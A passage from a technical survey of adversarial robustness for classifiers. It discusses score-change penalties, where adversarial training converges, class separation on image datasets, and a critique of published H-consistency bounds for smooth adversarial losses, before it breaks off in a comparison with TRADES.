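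When all points have the same margin, any positive weight norm gives the same predictions, so accuracy changes only if the weights collapse to zero. When margins differ, the best direction for the weights also depends on their norm. Suppose a two-class problem has two input coordinates, and let $z$ be an input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that a prediction is correct when $w \cdot z > 0$. Let 90% of the points $z$ lie at (0.6, 0.2) and 10% at (−0.2, 0.2), with $\gamma = 0.1$. The direction (0, 1) gives every point a margin of 0.2 and makes the classifier robust everywhere.

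The unsquared penalty with $\nu = 1$ instead gives the weights (2.11, 1.05). In that direction, the large group has a margin of 0.63 and the small group −0.09, so the classifier gets 10% of the clean points wrong. With this penalty, the classifier gets the small group right only when $\nu$ is below 0.28, and robustly only when $\nu$ is below about 0.10. The squared penalty with $\nu = 1$ also misclassifies the small group.

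In a linear model, the penalty depends only on the norm of the weights, so it can affect their direction only by keeping the norm small. When the weights are small, the logistic loss is nearly a straight line and minimising it mostly raises the average margin, whereas the points with the smallest margins dominate the loss when the weights are large. A larger $\nu$ can therefore lower both clean and robust accuracy.

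The average margin may still be the right target for deep networks. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found evidence that ordinary training of deep models raises the minimum margin but lowers the average margin, which hurts robustness. When they added a term that promotes the average margin, robustness improved. A penalty that favours the average could help in the same way, provided that it does not make results worse for small groups with atypical inputs.

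### Where adversarial training converges

If the adversarial loss has no minimum, the result of training depends on the path that gradient descent takes. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that, for linear logistic regression on robustly separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the robust max-margin direction at any constant step size. This direction maximises the smallest margin left after the worst perturbation. Li and colleagues had shown the same convergence in 2020 for step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

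Convergence is slow. If the largest attainable robust margin is $g$ and the step size is $\eta$, the component of the weights in this direction after $t$ steps is at least

$$\frac{1}{g}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\eta g^2 t}{2}\Big).$$

For $g = 0.2$ and $\eta = 1$, this is about 15 after a thousand steps and 50 after a million. The error in the direction shrinks in proportion to $\log\log t / \log t$, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster.

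That dataset has two points with the same label, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Perturbations can be up to 0.25 in the maximum norm. Ordinary training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which gives the largest clean margin. An attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero, so the direction with the largest robust margin is (1, 0), where that margin is 0.25. Even so, with the score-change penalty and $\nu = 1$, the best weights are exactly zero.

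Under Euclidean perturbations, the robust and ordinary max-margin directions are the same, because the attack lowers the margin by $\gamma$ for every unit-length weight vector. In the two-group example, both are (0, 1). Adversarial training that stops early may not reach this direction. Among models with a given weight norm, the one with the lowest adversarial loss is robust on all points only if the norm is above 10.4. The best direction at a fixed norm is similar for the two objectives, and the main difference is that adversarial training lets the norm keep growing.

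The unlimited growth comes from the logistic loss. With squared error and a linear model, a point with residual $r$ has a worst-case loss of

$$\big(|r| + \gamma\|w\|_2\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma|r|\,\|w\|_2 + \gamma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The last term remains even when the model fits the data exactly, so adversarial training itself includes a permanent weight penalty. Sabelli (2026) analysed this case for Gaussian inputs in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* and found that, up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would under ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a weight penalty that adapt during training.

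### Experiments with weight penalties

For a two-class linear model and maximum-norm perturbations, the score-change penalty is L1 weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights), so experiments with L1 decay on such models test it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images under perturbations of up to 0.25. Galloway and colleagues repeated the experiment with strong L1 weight decay, which cut the error under attack to 43% but raised the clean error to about 4%. Much stronger decay cut the error under attack to 25%, but they doubted that one such figure is evidence of real robustness.

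Results for deeper networks are mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of an MNIST network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training got stuck at over 5% error, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Adversarial training, however, worked well with a radius of 0.25. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) retested weight decay on a small convolutional network and found that strong L2 weight decay increased the size of the perturbations needed to fool it.

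Weight decay is cruder than the score-change penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that L1 decay in a multi-class model overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it assumes the attacker can perturb the input separately for each class's score, and that the overestimate is even larger in deep networks. The score-change penalty uses a single altered input for all classes and measures how far the scores actually move. Like weight decay, however, it still applies when the margin is large.

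As Goodfellow and colleagues note, a linear model cannot be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs. But if balls around points of different classes do not overlap, a sufficiently flexible deep network can keep its scores constant inside each ball and change them only in between. The score-change penalty is then zero, however large the scores, and both objectives can approach a loss of zero.

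*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that jumps from one class to the other halfway between two points. Its slope is infinite at the jump, but its output is constant around both points. Robustness therefore does not require a small Lipschitz constant everywhere, and neither does the score-change penalty.

### Class separation and local Lipschitzness

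In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the balls overlap by measuring the maximum-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
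| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of a large photograph collection) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distance is more than twice the radius in every case, so the balls do not overlap. The SVHN figure excludes three duplicate or very noisy images, and the Restricted ImageNet figure also excludes a few.

Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose points of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Let $f_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of class $i$, divided by $r$, and predict the class with the lowest value. At a data point, the value for the true class is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so the true class stays lowest. The function's slope is at most $1/r$ within distance $r$ of the data, so it is locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$.

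The two-class version of this classifier has a score of at least 1 in the correct direction at every data point, and an alteration of size $\gamma$ changes the score by at most $\gamma/r$. Multiplying the score by $s$ gives a penalised loss of at most $\log(1 + e^{-s}) + \nu s\gamma/r$. This is the linear example with $r$ in place of $m$, so some positive $s$ gives a lower loss than the zero model whenever $r > 2\nu\gamma$. For $\nu = 1$, CIFAR-10 meets this condition, since $r = 0.106$ and $2\gamma = 0.062$, but SVHN does not, since $r = 0.047$. The model need not collapse on SVHN, however, because the calculation uses the closest pair of images and most pairs are further apart.

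Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants of trained networks. For each test image, they searched the ball for the largest ratio of the total change in the outputs to the size of the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 results below include TRADES with three values of $\beta$, the weight on its penalty. Robust accuracy is measured against ten steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

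| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 8.13 |

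The robust networks are much less sensitive than the ordinary one, but low sensitivity alone does not ensure high robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with $\beta = 1$ have nearly equal Lipschitz estimates, yet TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. Such mismatches can arise because the estimate depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all the scores halves the estimate without changing any prediction. Shrinking the scores is also the easiest way for a network to reduce the score-change penalty.

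Stronger penalties eventually reduce accuracy, at a point that depends on the network. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 in a small network lowered the Lipschitz estimate from 7.83 to 2.87, but clean accuracy fell from 98.96% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. In a larger network, the same change slightly raised both accuracies. This fits the contrast between linear and flexible models, because a network with too little capacity to flatten its scores locally has to shrink them instead. The best $\nu$ probably depends on the architecture for the same reason, although these experiments did not use the score-change penalty.

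Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets. They point to poor generalisation. Adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but 83.51% on the test images, and robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed both gaps.

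A robust classifier can exist without a learning algorithm being able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. An algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy from samples, because the sign of one fragile coordinate always gives the label. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family. The theorem applies to this family and not to photographs, but it shows that class separation alone is not enough to conclude that better training would remove the trade-off.

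### Excessive invariance

A classifier can also respond too little to its input. For example, it may still predict 3 after a picture of a 3 has been altered so that people read it as an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) calls this an invariance-based adversarial example and finds that classifiers trained to be robust within a norm ball are more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that, on MNIST, more robust models disagree with human labels on such images more often.

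Yang and colleagues' distances do not rule this out, because they cover only images already in the dataset, and an attacker can construct new images in between. If one of these lies in the ball around a training image but belongs to another class, adversarial training teaches the network the wrong label for it. The score-change penalty is stricter because it discourages almost any change in the scores, even one that leaves the prediction the same.

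*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that adversarial training can also increase the distance to the decision boundary along adversarial directions by more than robustness requires. With larger perturbation radii, the boundary moves into regions occupied by natural images of other classes, which may be why clean accuracy falls. The score-change penalty does not train on altered images with fixed labels, so it does not push the boundary in this way. It could still cause excessive invariance by flattening the scores, and the clean and robust accuracies that Awasthi and colleagues report for PSAL would not show this.

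## What the consistency theorems prove

Consistency guarantees are the main theoretical argument for smooth adversarial losses. Such a guarantee means that a model with near-minimal surrogate loss also has a near-minimal error rate. The published theorems bound a model's robust error by its smooth adversarial loss, but they do not prove that minimising this loss minimises the robust error, and in some simple cases it does not.

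### Consistency and the minimizability gap

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that training can choose from, such as all possible weights of one network. For a loss $\ell$, let $R_\ell(h)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ over the data distribution and $R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H})$ the lowest expected loss in $\mathcal{H}$. The difference between them is the excess loss of $h$. A surrogate $\ell$ is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent for a target loss $t$ if, for every data distribution and every sequence of models $h_1, h_2, \dots$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

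$$R_\ell(h_k) - R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H}) \to 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_t(h_k) - R^*_t(\mathcal{H}) \to 0 .$$

Bayes-consistency is the special case in which $\mathcal{H}$ contains all measurable functions. Cross-entropy is Bayes-consistent for the ordinary zero-one loss, but no real network can represent all of these functions. As Zhong recounts, Long and Servedio found in 2013 that when the set of models is restricted, some losses that are not Bayes-consistent can clearly outperform one that is.

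Both properties describe a limit, so they give no information about a model whose surrogate loss is merely low. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound does:

$$R_t(h) - R^*_t(\mathcal{H}) \le f\big(R_\ell(h) - R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H})\big) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H},$$

where $f$ is a non-decreasing function. For cross-entropy and the ordinary zero-one loss, Mao and colleagues proved a bound with $f(z) = \sqrt{2z}$. If a model's cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the best in $\mathcal{H}$, its error rate is within 0.1 of the best.

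This simple form holds only if a quantity called the minimizability gap is zero. Let $c_\ell(h,x)$ be the loss of model $h$ at input $x$, averaged over the labels that can occur there. The gap is

$$M_\ell(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_x\big[c_\ell(h,x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} c_\ell(h,x)\Big].$$

The first term uses one model for all inputs. The second allows a different model for each input, so it cannot be larger. Suppose a two-class model has the single score $h(x) = wx$, and the data consist of two equally likely inputs, $x = 1$ with label +1 and $x = 2$ with label −1. The first input needs a positive $w$ and the second a negative one, so no single $w$ classifies both correctly. The lowest error rate with one $w$ is therefore 0.5, while the lowest error at each input separately is 0, so the gap is 0.5. For cross-entropy, the best single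 weight is −0.42, with an average loss of 0.64, while the loss at either input alone can be made arbitrarily close to 0, so the gap is 0.64.

With gaps included, Mao and colleagues' bound for cross-entropy becomes

$$R_{0-1}(h) - R^*_{0-1}(\mathcal{H}) + M_{0-1}(\mathcal{H}) \le \sqrt{2\big(R_\ell(h) - R^*_\ell(\mathcal{H}) + M_\ell(\mathcal{H})\big)} .$$

At the best weight in the example, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{1.28} \approx 1.13$. The bound therefore allows an excess error of up to 0.63, although the actual excess is zero.

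For ordinary losses the gap disappears when $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function, because a model can then choose its scores at each input independently. Adversarial losses depend on the scores throughout a ball around each input, and these balls can overlap. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely and always have different labels, and $\gamma = 0.6$. An attacker can move either input to 0.5, where a classifier has to pick one label, so any classifier can be fooled on at least one of the two inputs. Because a classifier could be robust at either input alone, the gap of the adversarial zero-one loss is 0.5 even if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function.

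### Why convex supremum-based losses fail

The work on smooth adversarial losses grew out of a negative result by Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. It concerns binary classification with a supremum-based loss built from a convex, non-increasing function $\Phi$. This loss is not $\mathcal{H}$-calibrated for the adversarial zero-one loss if the set of models $\mathcal{H}$ meets two conditions. $\mathcal{H}$ must contain the function that is zero everywhere and, for each input, one model whose score is positive throughout the perturbation ball and another whose score is negative throughout. Calibration is the counterpart of consistency at a single input, and it requires that a nearly optimal surrogate loss there imply a nearly optimal target loss.

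One input is enough to see why. Suppose both labels are equally likely at $x$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest scores that a model gives in the ball. Then

$$\tfrac12 \Phi(a) + \tfrac12 \Phi(-b) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big) \;\ge\; \Phi(0).$$

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second holds because $a \le b$ and $\Phi$ is non-increasing. The zero function therefore attains the lowest possible surrogate loss, $\Phi(0)$. Its robust error is 1, because the adversarial zero-one loss counts a tie as a mistake, while a model with a positive score throughout the ball has a robust error of only 1/2. Since a distribution may consist of this one input, the loss is not $\mathcal{H}$-consistent either.

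The argument does not depend on how ties are treated. If the score rises through zero inside the ball, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, the surrogate loss is $\Phi(-\varepsilon)$, which approaches the minimum as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but an attacker can still cause a mistake whichever label occurs.

In ordinary classification this input causes no problem, because every prediction is wrong half the time. When the input can be perturbed, an undecided model does worse than one that firmly predicts either class, yet a convex loss is lowest for the undecided model. The $\rho$-margin loss favours the firm prediction. At this input, the zero function has an expected loss of 1, whereas a model that scores at least $\rho$ throughout the perturbation ball has an expected loss of one half.

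Overlapping balls can cause the same failure even when the labels are certain. If an attacker can move the inputs 0 and 1 to 0.5, the zero function again minimises every convex supremum-based loss. Its robust error is 1, although the best possible is 0.5.

Neither argument applies if the labels are certain and some model is robust on every input. Adversarial training with cross-entropy is consistent on such data, provided that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a continuous model that is robust on every input and every version of that model with its scores multiplied by a constant above 1. Increasing the constant brings the cross-entropy at the worst points towards zero, so the infimum of the loss is zero. A misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so the robust error is at most the average supremum-based cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$. Any sequence of models whose loss approaches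 zero therefore also approaches zero robust error.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues warn that losses without calibration can lead to poor solutions even when zero error is attainable. The model families they study mostly have fixed or bounded weights, which can prevent a model from scaling up its scores. They also suggest that the lack of calibration may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, Yang and colleagues found robust accuracy to be about 50 points higher on training images than on test images. Minimising the convex loss therefore did produce robustness on the training images, which is evidence for another explanation.

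### The bound for sum losses

The positive results begin with a supremum-based loss that is not convex, the worst-case sum of $\rho$-margin losses:

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{sum}}(h,x,y) = \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \sum_{y' \neq y} \Phi_\rho\big(h(x',y) - h(x',y')\big).$$

Write $R_\gamma$ and $M_\gamma$ for the robust error and the minimizability gap of the adversarial zero-one loss, and $R_{\text{sum}}$ and $M_{\text{sum}}$ for the same quantities with $\tilde\ell_{\text{sum}}$. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for every distribution and every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

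$$R_\gamma(h) - R^*_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; R_{\text{sum}}(h) - R^*_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H}) - M_\gamma(\mathcal{H}).$$

The theorem assumes that the set $\mathcal{H}$ is symmetric and locally $\rho$-consistent. Symmetric means that each class's scoring function can be chosen independently from the same family. Locally $\rho$-consistent means that, for each input, some model in $\mathcal{H}$ ranks the classes in the same order throughout the perturbation ball, with every two class scores at least $\rho$ apart.

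Local $\rho$-consistency is easy to satisfy. Awasthi and colleagues verify it for neural networks by setting the weights on the input to zero and keeping only the biases, so that the network gives every input the same scores. The condition therefore does not require any model to be robust on two inputs with different labels. Linear models also need biases to satisfy it, since without them all scores are equal at the origin.

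Awasthi and colleagues state that the theorem also covers softmax outputs. Softmax outputs do not meet their definition of symmetry, because probabilities have to sum to 1 and cannot be chosen independently. The proof still holds, because it only needs $\mathcal{H}$ to contain every model obtained by swapping the classes of another. But the condition on $\rho$ becomes very restrictive. If $n$ probabilities are all at least $\rho$ apart, their sum is at least $\rho\,n(n-1)/2$, so $\rho$ cannot exceed $2/(n(n-1))$, which is 0.022 for ten classes. The value used for PSAL on CIFAR-10, $\rho = 1$, can therefore meet the theorem's condition only for raw scores.

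The proof compares the two losses at one input at a time. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some input. The best possible model ranks them in that order throughout the ball, with gaps of at least $\rho$. Local $\rho$-consistency and symmetry ensure that $\mathcal{H}$ contains such a model. Each class ranked above the true one adds exactly 1 to the loss, and each class below adds 0, so the expected loss is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The table compares this model with others, all with gaps of at least $\rho$ except where two classes swap ranks.

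| Ranking of the classes in the ball | Sum loss | Excess sum loss | Robust error | Excess robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 at the clean input, 2, 1, 3 elsewhere | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

At each input, the excess sum loss is never smaller than the excess robust error. To prove this in the general case, Awasthi and colleagues use the rearrangement inequality, which states that a sum of products $\sum_i a_i b_i$ is largest when both lists are in the same order. It implies that misplacing the lower-ranked classes can only add to the excess sum loss. The rest of the excess sum loss is the probability lost by putting the wrong class first, plus the predicted class's own probability if the prediction changes somewhere in the ball, as in the last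 row. These two amounts sum to the excess robust error. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem, and the gaps appear because the best model at one input may differ from the best at another.

The gaps also conceal how little the theorem adds to a plain upper bound. Substituting their definitions makes both best-in-class terms cancel. Let $K(x)$ be the average number of classes that are more probable than the true one at $x$, which is 0.5 in the example, and let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class. Under the theorem's conditions, the inequality is equivalent to

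$$R_\gamma(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{sum}}(h) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[K(x) - (1 - p_{\max}(x))\big].$$

In the example, the bracket is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. It is zero when there are two classes or when each input's label is certain. The theorem then reduces to the bound that the robust error is at most the expected sum loss, which holds by construction because the sum loss is at least 1 wherever an attacker can cause a mistake. The theorem becomes a consistency result only when the minimizability gaps vanish or cancel, which requires a separate proof for each combination of model family and data.

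### The comp-sum bound and its constant

Mao and colleagues proved a similar theorem for comp-sum losses. Their supremum-based loss applies the concave function $\Phi^\tau$ to the sum of $\rho$-margin losses before taking the largest value in the ball. With $R_\tau$ and $M_\tau$ for its expected value and gap, the published bound is

$$R_\gamma(h) - R^*_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Phi^\tau(1)\,\big[R_\tau(h) - R^*_\tau(\mathcal{H}) + M_\tau(\mathcal{H})\big] - M_\gamma(\mathcal{H}),$$

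under the same two conditions on $\mathcal{H}$.

The factor $\Phi^\tau(1)$ cannot be right. Take two classes, $\tau = 1$, and a distribution with a single input whose label is certain. Both gaps are zero, as they always are for a single input, and so are the best values of both losses. A model that confidently predicts the wrong class throughout the ball has a robust error of 1 and a surrogate loss of $\log(1+1) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The right-hand side is then $(\log 2)^2 \approx 0.48$, which is less than the robust error of 1.

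The theorem holds if the factor in its bound is $1/\Phi^\tau(1)$. When $k$ classes rank above the true one, the surrogate loss is at least $\Phi^\tau(k)$, and it is at least $\Phi^\tau(1)$ whenever an attacker can cause a mistake. For $k \ge 1$, $\Phi^\tau(k)$ is the sum of $\Phi^\tau(1)$ and a remainder that grows with $k$. The $\Phi^\tau(1)$ term contributes exactly $\Phi^\tau(1)$ times the excess robust error to the excess surrogate loss, and by the rearrangement inequality, the remainder can only increase the excess surrogate loss. The excess surrogate loss at an input is therefore at least $\Phi^\tau(1)$ times the excess robust error, and dividing by $\Phi^\tau(1)$ gives the corrected bound. In the example with one input, both sides of this bound equal 1, so no smaller factor would work.

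| $\tau$ | Published factor | Corrected factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum-exponential) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| 2 (mean absolute error) | 0.50 | 2 |

Zhong's dissertation repeats the published factor in both the theorem and its corollary. The correction does not affect which losses are consistent, because a quantity that goes to zero still does so when multiplied by a constant. But it weakens the bound by a factor of 2.1 for cross-entropy and 4 for mean absolute error.

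### The corollaries for smooth adversarial losses

Neither theorem is about the smooth adversarial loss itself. Each paper extends its theorem by a corollary, which uses the fact that the smooth adversarial loss is at least as large as the supremum-based loss when $\nu$ is large enough. For sum losses, the result is

$$R_\gamma(h) - R^*_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; R_{\text{smooth}}(h) - R^*_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H}) - M_\gamma(\mathcal{H}).$$

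The corollary subtracts the lowest value of the supremum-based loss, $R^*_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H})$. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for the smooth adversarial loss would have to subtract $R^*_{\text{smooth}}(\mathcal{H})$, which is never smaller and usually larger. Even if training finds the best model and both gaps are zero, the right-hand side is still $R^*_{\text{smooth}}(\mathcal{H}) - R^*_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H})$. The corollaries are thus upper bounds on the robust error, but not $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds as both papers define them.

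The difference matters in the same example that rules out convex supremum-based losses, where one input $x$ has two equally likely labels. PSAL's clean term for CIFAR-10, the $\rho$-logistic loss, is convex, so its average over the two labels is lowest when the score at $x$ is zero. The zero function also has a score-change penalty of zero, so it minimises the smooth adversarial loss, with a value of 1. The zero function's robust error is 1, and the best possible is 0.5. The corollary therefore holds with equality, since the excess robust error and the right-hand side are both $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

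The smooth adversarial loss with this clean term is therefore not $\mathcal{H}$-consistent for the usual families of models. The argument relies only on the clean term being convex, so it also applies to cross-entropy and the $\rho$-exponential loss, and squaring the penalty does not change the result. As with adversarial training, a score that rises gently through zero gives the same result without ties. Keeping the $\rho$-margin loss as the clean term avoids this failure. Awasthi and colleagues use that version in their theoretical comparison with TRADES, but not in their experiments.

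When the family of models is restricted, minimising the loss can miss a robust model even if one exists and the labels are certain. Both conditions hold in the previous section's linear example with two groups of points, but the weights that minimise cross-entropy plus the unsquared penalty with $\nu = 1$ have a robust error of 10%. The smooth adversarial loss at those weights is 0.50, so the corollary, with the corrected factor, bounds the robust error by $0.50/\log 2 \approx 0.72$. This bound is correct, but we cannot tell from it that a better model exists. Supremum-based cross-entropy is consistent on these data if the weights can be arbitrarily large.

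The bound can stay above zero even when a model has the lowest possible robust error. Suppose the two labels at a single input have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The best model for PSAL's loss gives a constant score throughout the ball around that input, and the score favours the more likely label. This also gives the lowest possible robust error. The model's loss is 0.72, while the best supremum-based sum loss is 0.2, so the corollary allows an excess robust error of up to 0.52, although the actual excess is zero.

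For an already trained model, the corollary is informative only when the model's expected smooth adversarial loss is low. When each input's label is certain, the corollary bounds the robust error by the expected loss, so the bound is uninformative if the loss is 1 or more. Getting below 1 is demanding for PSAL on CIFAR-10, where the loss is a sum over nine rival classes. If all nine score differences were equal and no perturbation changed them, each would have to exceed 2.5.

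The bounds also concern expected losses over the whole distribution, whereas training minimises an average over a finite sample. For ordinary comp-sum losses, Mao and colleagues add a term that depends on the complexity of the model family and the sample size. An adversarial version would need a similar term, which would probably not be small, because robust accuracy differs greatly between training and test images.

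### The case for assuming realisability

Awasthi and colleagues focus on realisable problems, in which some model in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero robust error, and do not claim consistency for every distribution. In realisable problems, the gap $M_\gamma(\mathcal{H})$ is zero because it always lies between zero and the lowest robust error. They add that $M_{\text{sum}}(\mathcal{H})$ is also zero under a natural condition on the surrogate, for example if the scores of a robust model can be scaled up until every margin in every ball is at least $\rho$.

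They give two reasons for the assumption. The first is that no continuous surrogate is consistent for all distributions, even for linear models with weight vectors of length 1, so consistency for all distributions is too much to ask. The second is empirical: according to Awasthi and colleagues, it is not hard to reach 100% robust accuracy by training a network on the training and test images together.

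The empirical argument shows that networks are flexible enough to be robust on a particular set of images. It is weaker evidence about the distribution the images come from, because a network with enough capacity can fit a finite set in ways that do not extend to new images. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is also only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distance between classes separately support the assumption, though they too cover only images in the datasets. Mao and colleagues go further and state that the gaps are zero "in most common cases". The example with overlapping balls is an exception, even for a family that contains every function.

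The supremum-based sum loss is consistent under realisability if the surrogate's gap also vanishes. Realisability does not guarantee consistency for the smooth adversarial loss, as the two-group example shows. The smooth adversarial loss is consistent if its lowest attainable value is zero. As the previous section explained, a sufficiently flexible network can approach zero loss when the balls of different classes do not overlap. But supremum-based cross-entropy is also consistent on such data, so consistency is no reason to prefer the smooth adversarial loss to adversarial training there.

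### Other results on adversarial consistency

Research on this question started with linear models. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved in 2020 that convex losses are not calibrated for the adversarial zero-one loss when the weight vector has length 1. They proposed losses for which $\Phi(t) + \Phi(-t)$ is quasi-concave, meaning it never dips between two higher values. Under some further conditions, these losses are calibrated in a slightly different sense. The $\rho$-margin loss qualifies exactly when $\rho$ is larger than $\gamma$.

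Bao and colleagues concluded that their losses were also consistent, but Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved this. They constructed a distribution on the unit disk in which a linear rule generates the labels and each label is then flipped with a probability that depends on the input's location. The original rule still has the lowest robust error, but minimising any continuous surrogate gives a different rule. The result covers ordinary losses at the clean input and the supremum-based versions of non-increasing losses, including the $\rho$-margin loss. Calibration is not enough for consistency because it is a condition on each input separately, whereas a linear model must use the same weights for all inputs. The minimizability gap measures the effect of this constraint, so the example does not contradict the bound for sum losses.

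Awasthi, Frank and colleagues also proved that the $\rho$-margin loss is consistent for linear models and some generalisations of them if the surrogate attains its minimum within the model family and some further conditions hold. They gave similar guarantees for supremum-based losses and networks with one hidden layer.

Other researchers have studied the case in which the model can be any function. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex surrogate is consistent in this setting either. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed characterised the supremum-based losses that are consistent for every two-class distribution. For a non-increasing loss that tends to zero at high margins, the condition is

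$$\inf_t \tfrac12\big(\Phi(t) + \Phi(-t)\big) < \Phi(0).$$

This condition requires some firm prediction to have a lower expected loss than a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. Convex losses never satisfy it. The $\rho$-margin loss does, because its expected loss is $1/2$ for a sufficiently firm prediction and $1$ at zero. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^t)$ is not convex but also fails, because its expected loss is $1/2$ at every score. This agrees with Zhong's result that, under mild assumptions, neither convex nor sigmoid supremum-based losses have a useful $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound.

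Frank showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions about the data, convex supremum-based losses are consistent on a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique in a suitable sense. It is not unique for an input with two equally likely labels, since always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are equally good. Zhong also derives adversarial bounds under Massart's noise condition, which excludes this input by requiring the label probabilities to stay away from one half.

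## Comparison with TRADES and other divergence penalties

Like the smooth adversarial loss, TRADES adds a penalty to an ordinary loss at the clean input, but its penalty measures the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the scores. When the model classifies an image confidently, a perturbation can change the scores a lot while barely changing the probabilities, so the two penalties for it can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

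### The natural error and the boundary error

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. An image can count towards the robust error for two reasons. Either the classifier gets the clean image wrong (natural error), or it gets the clean image right but some point in the ball has a different prediction (boundary error). Hence

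$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) = R_{\text{nat}}(h) + R_{\text{bdy}}(h).$$

Reducing the natural error can increase the boundary error. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the labels alternate in stripes of width $\gamma$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within $\gamma$ of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of one half and no boundary error, so its robust error is one half.

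Zhang and colleagues then bound each part for two classes and a single score $h(x)$. Let $\Phi$ be a non-increasing surrogate with $\Phi(0) \ge 1$. If the prediction changes between $x$ and $x'$, the product $h(x)h(x')$ is zero or negative, so $\Phi(h(x)h(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any $\lambda > 0$. Its largest value over the ball therefore bounds the boundary error. For the natural error they use a classical result for ordinary classification, which gives

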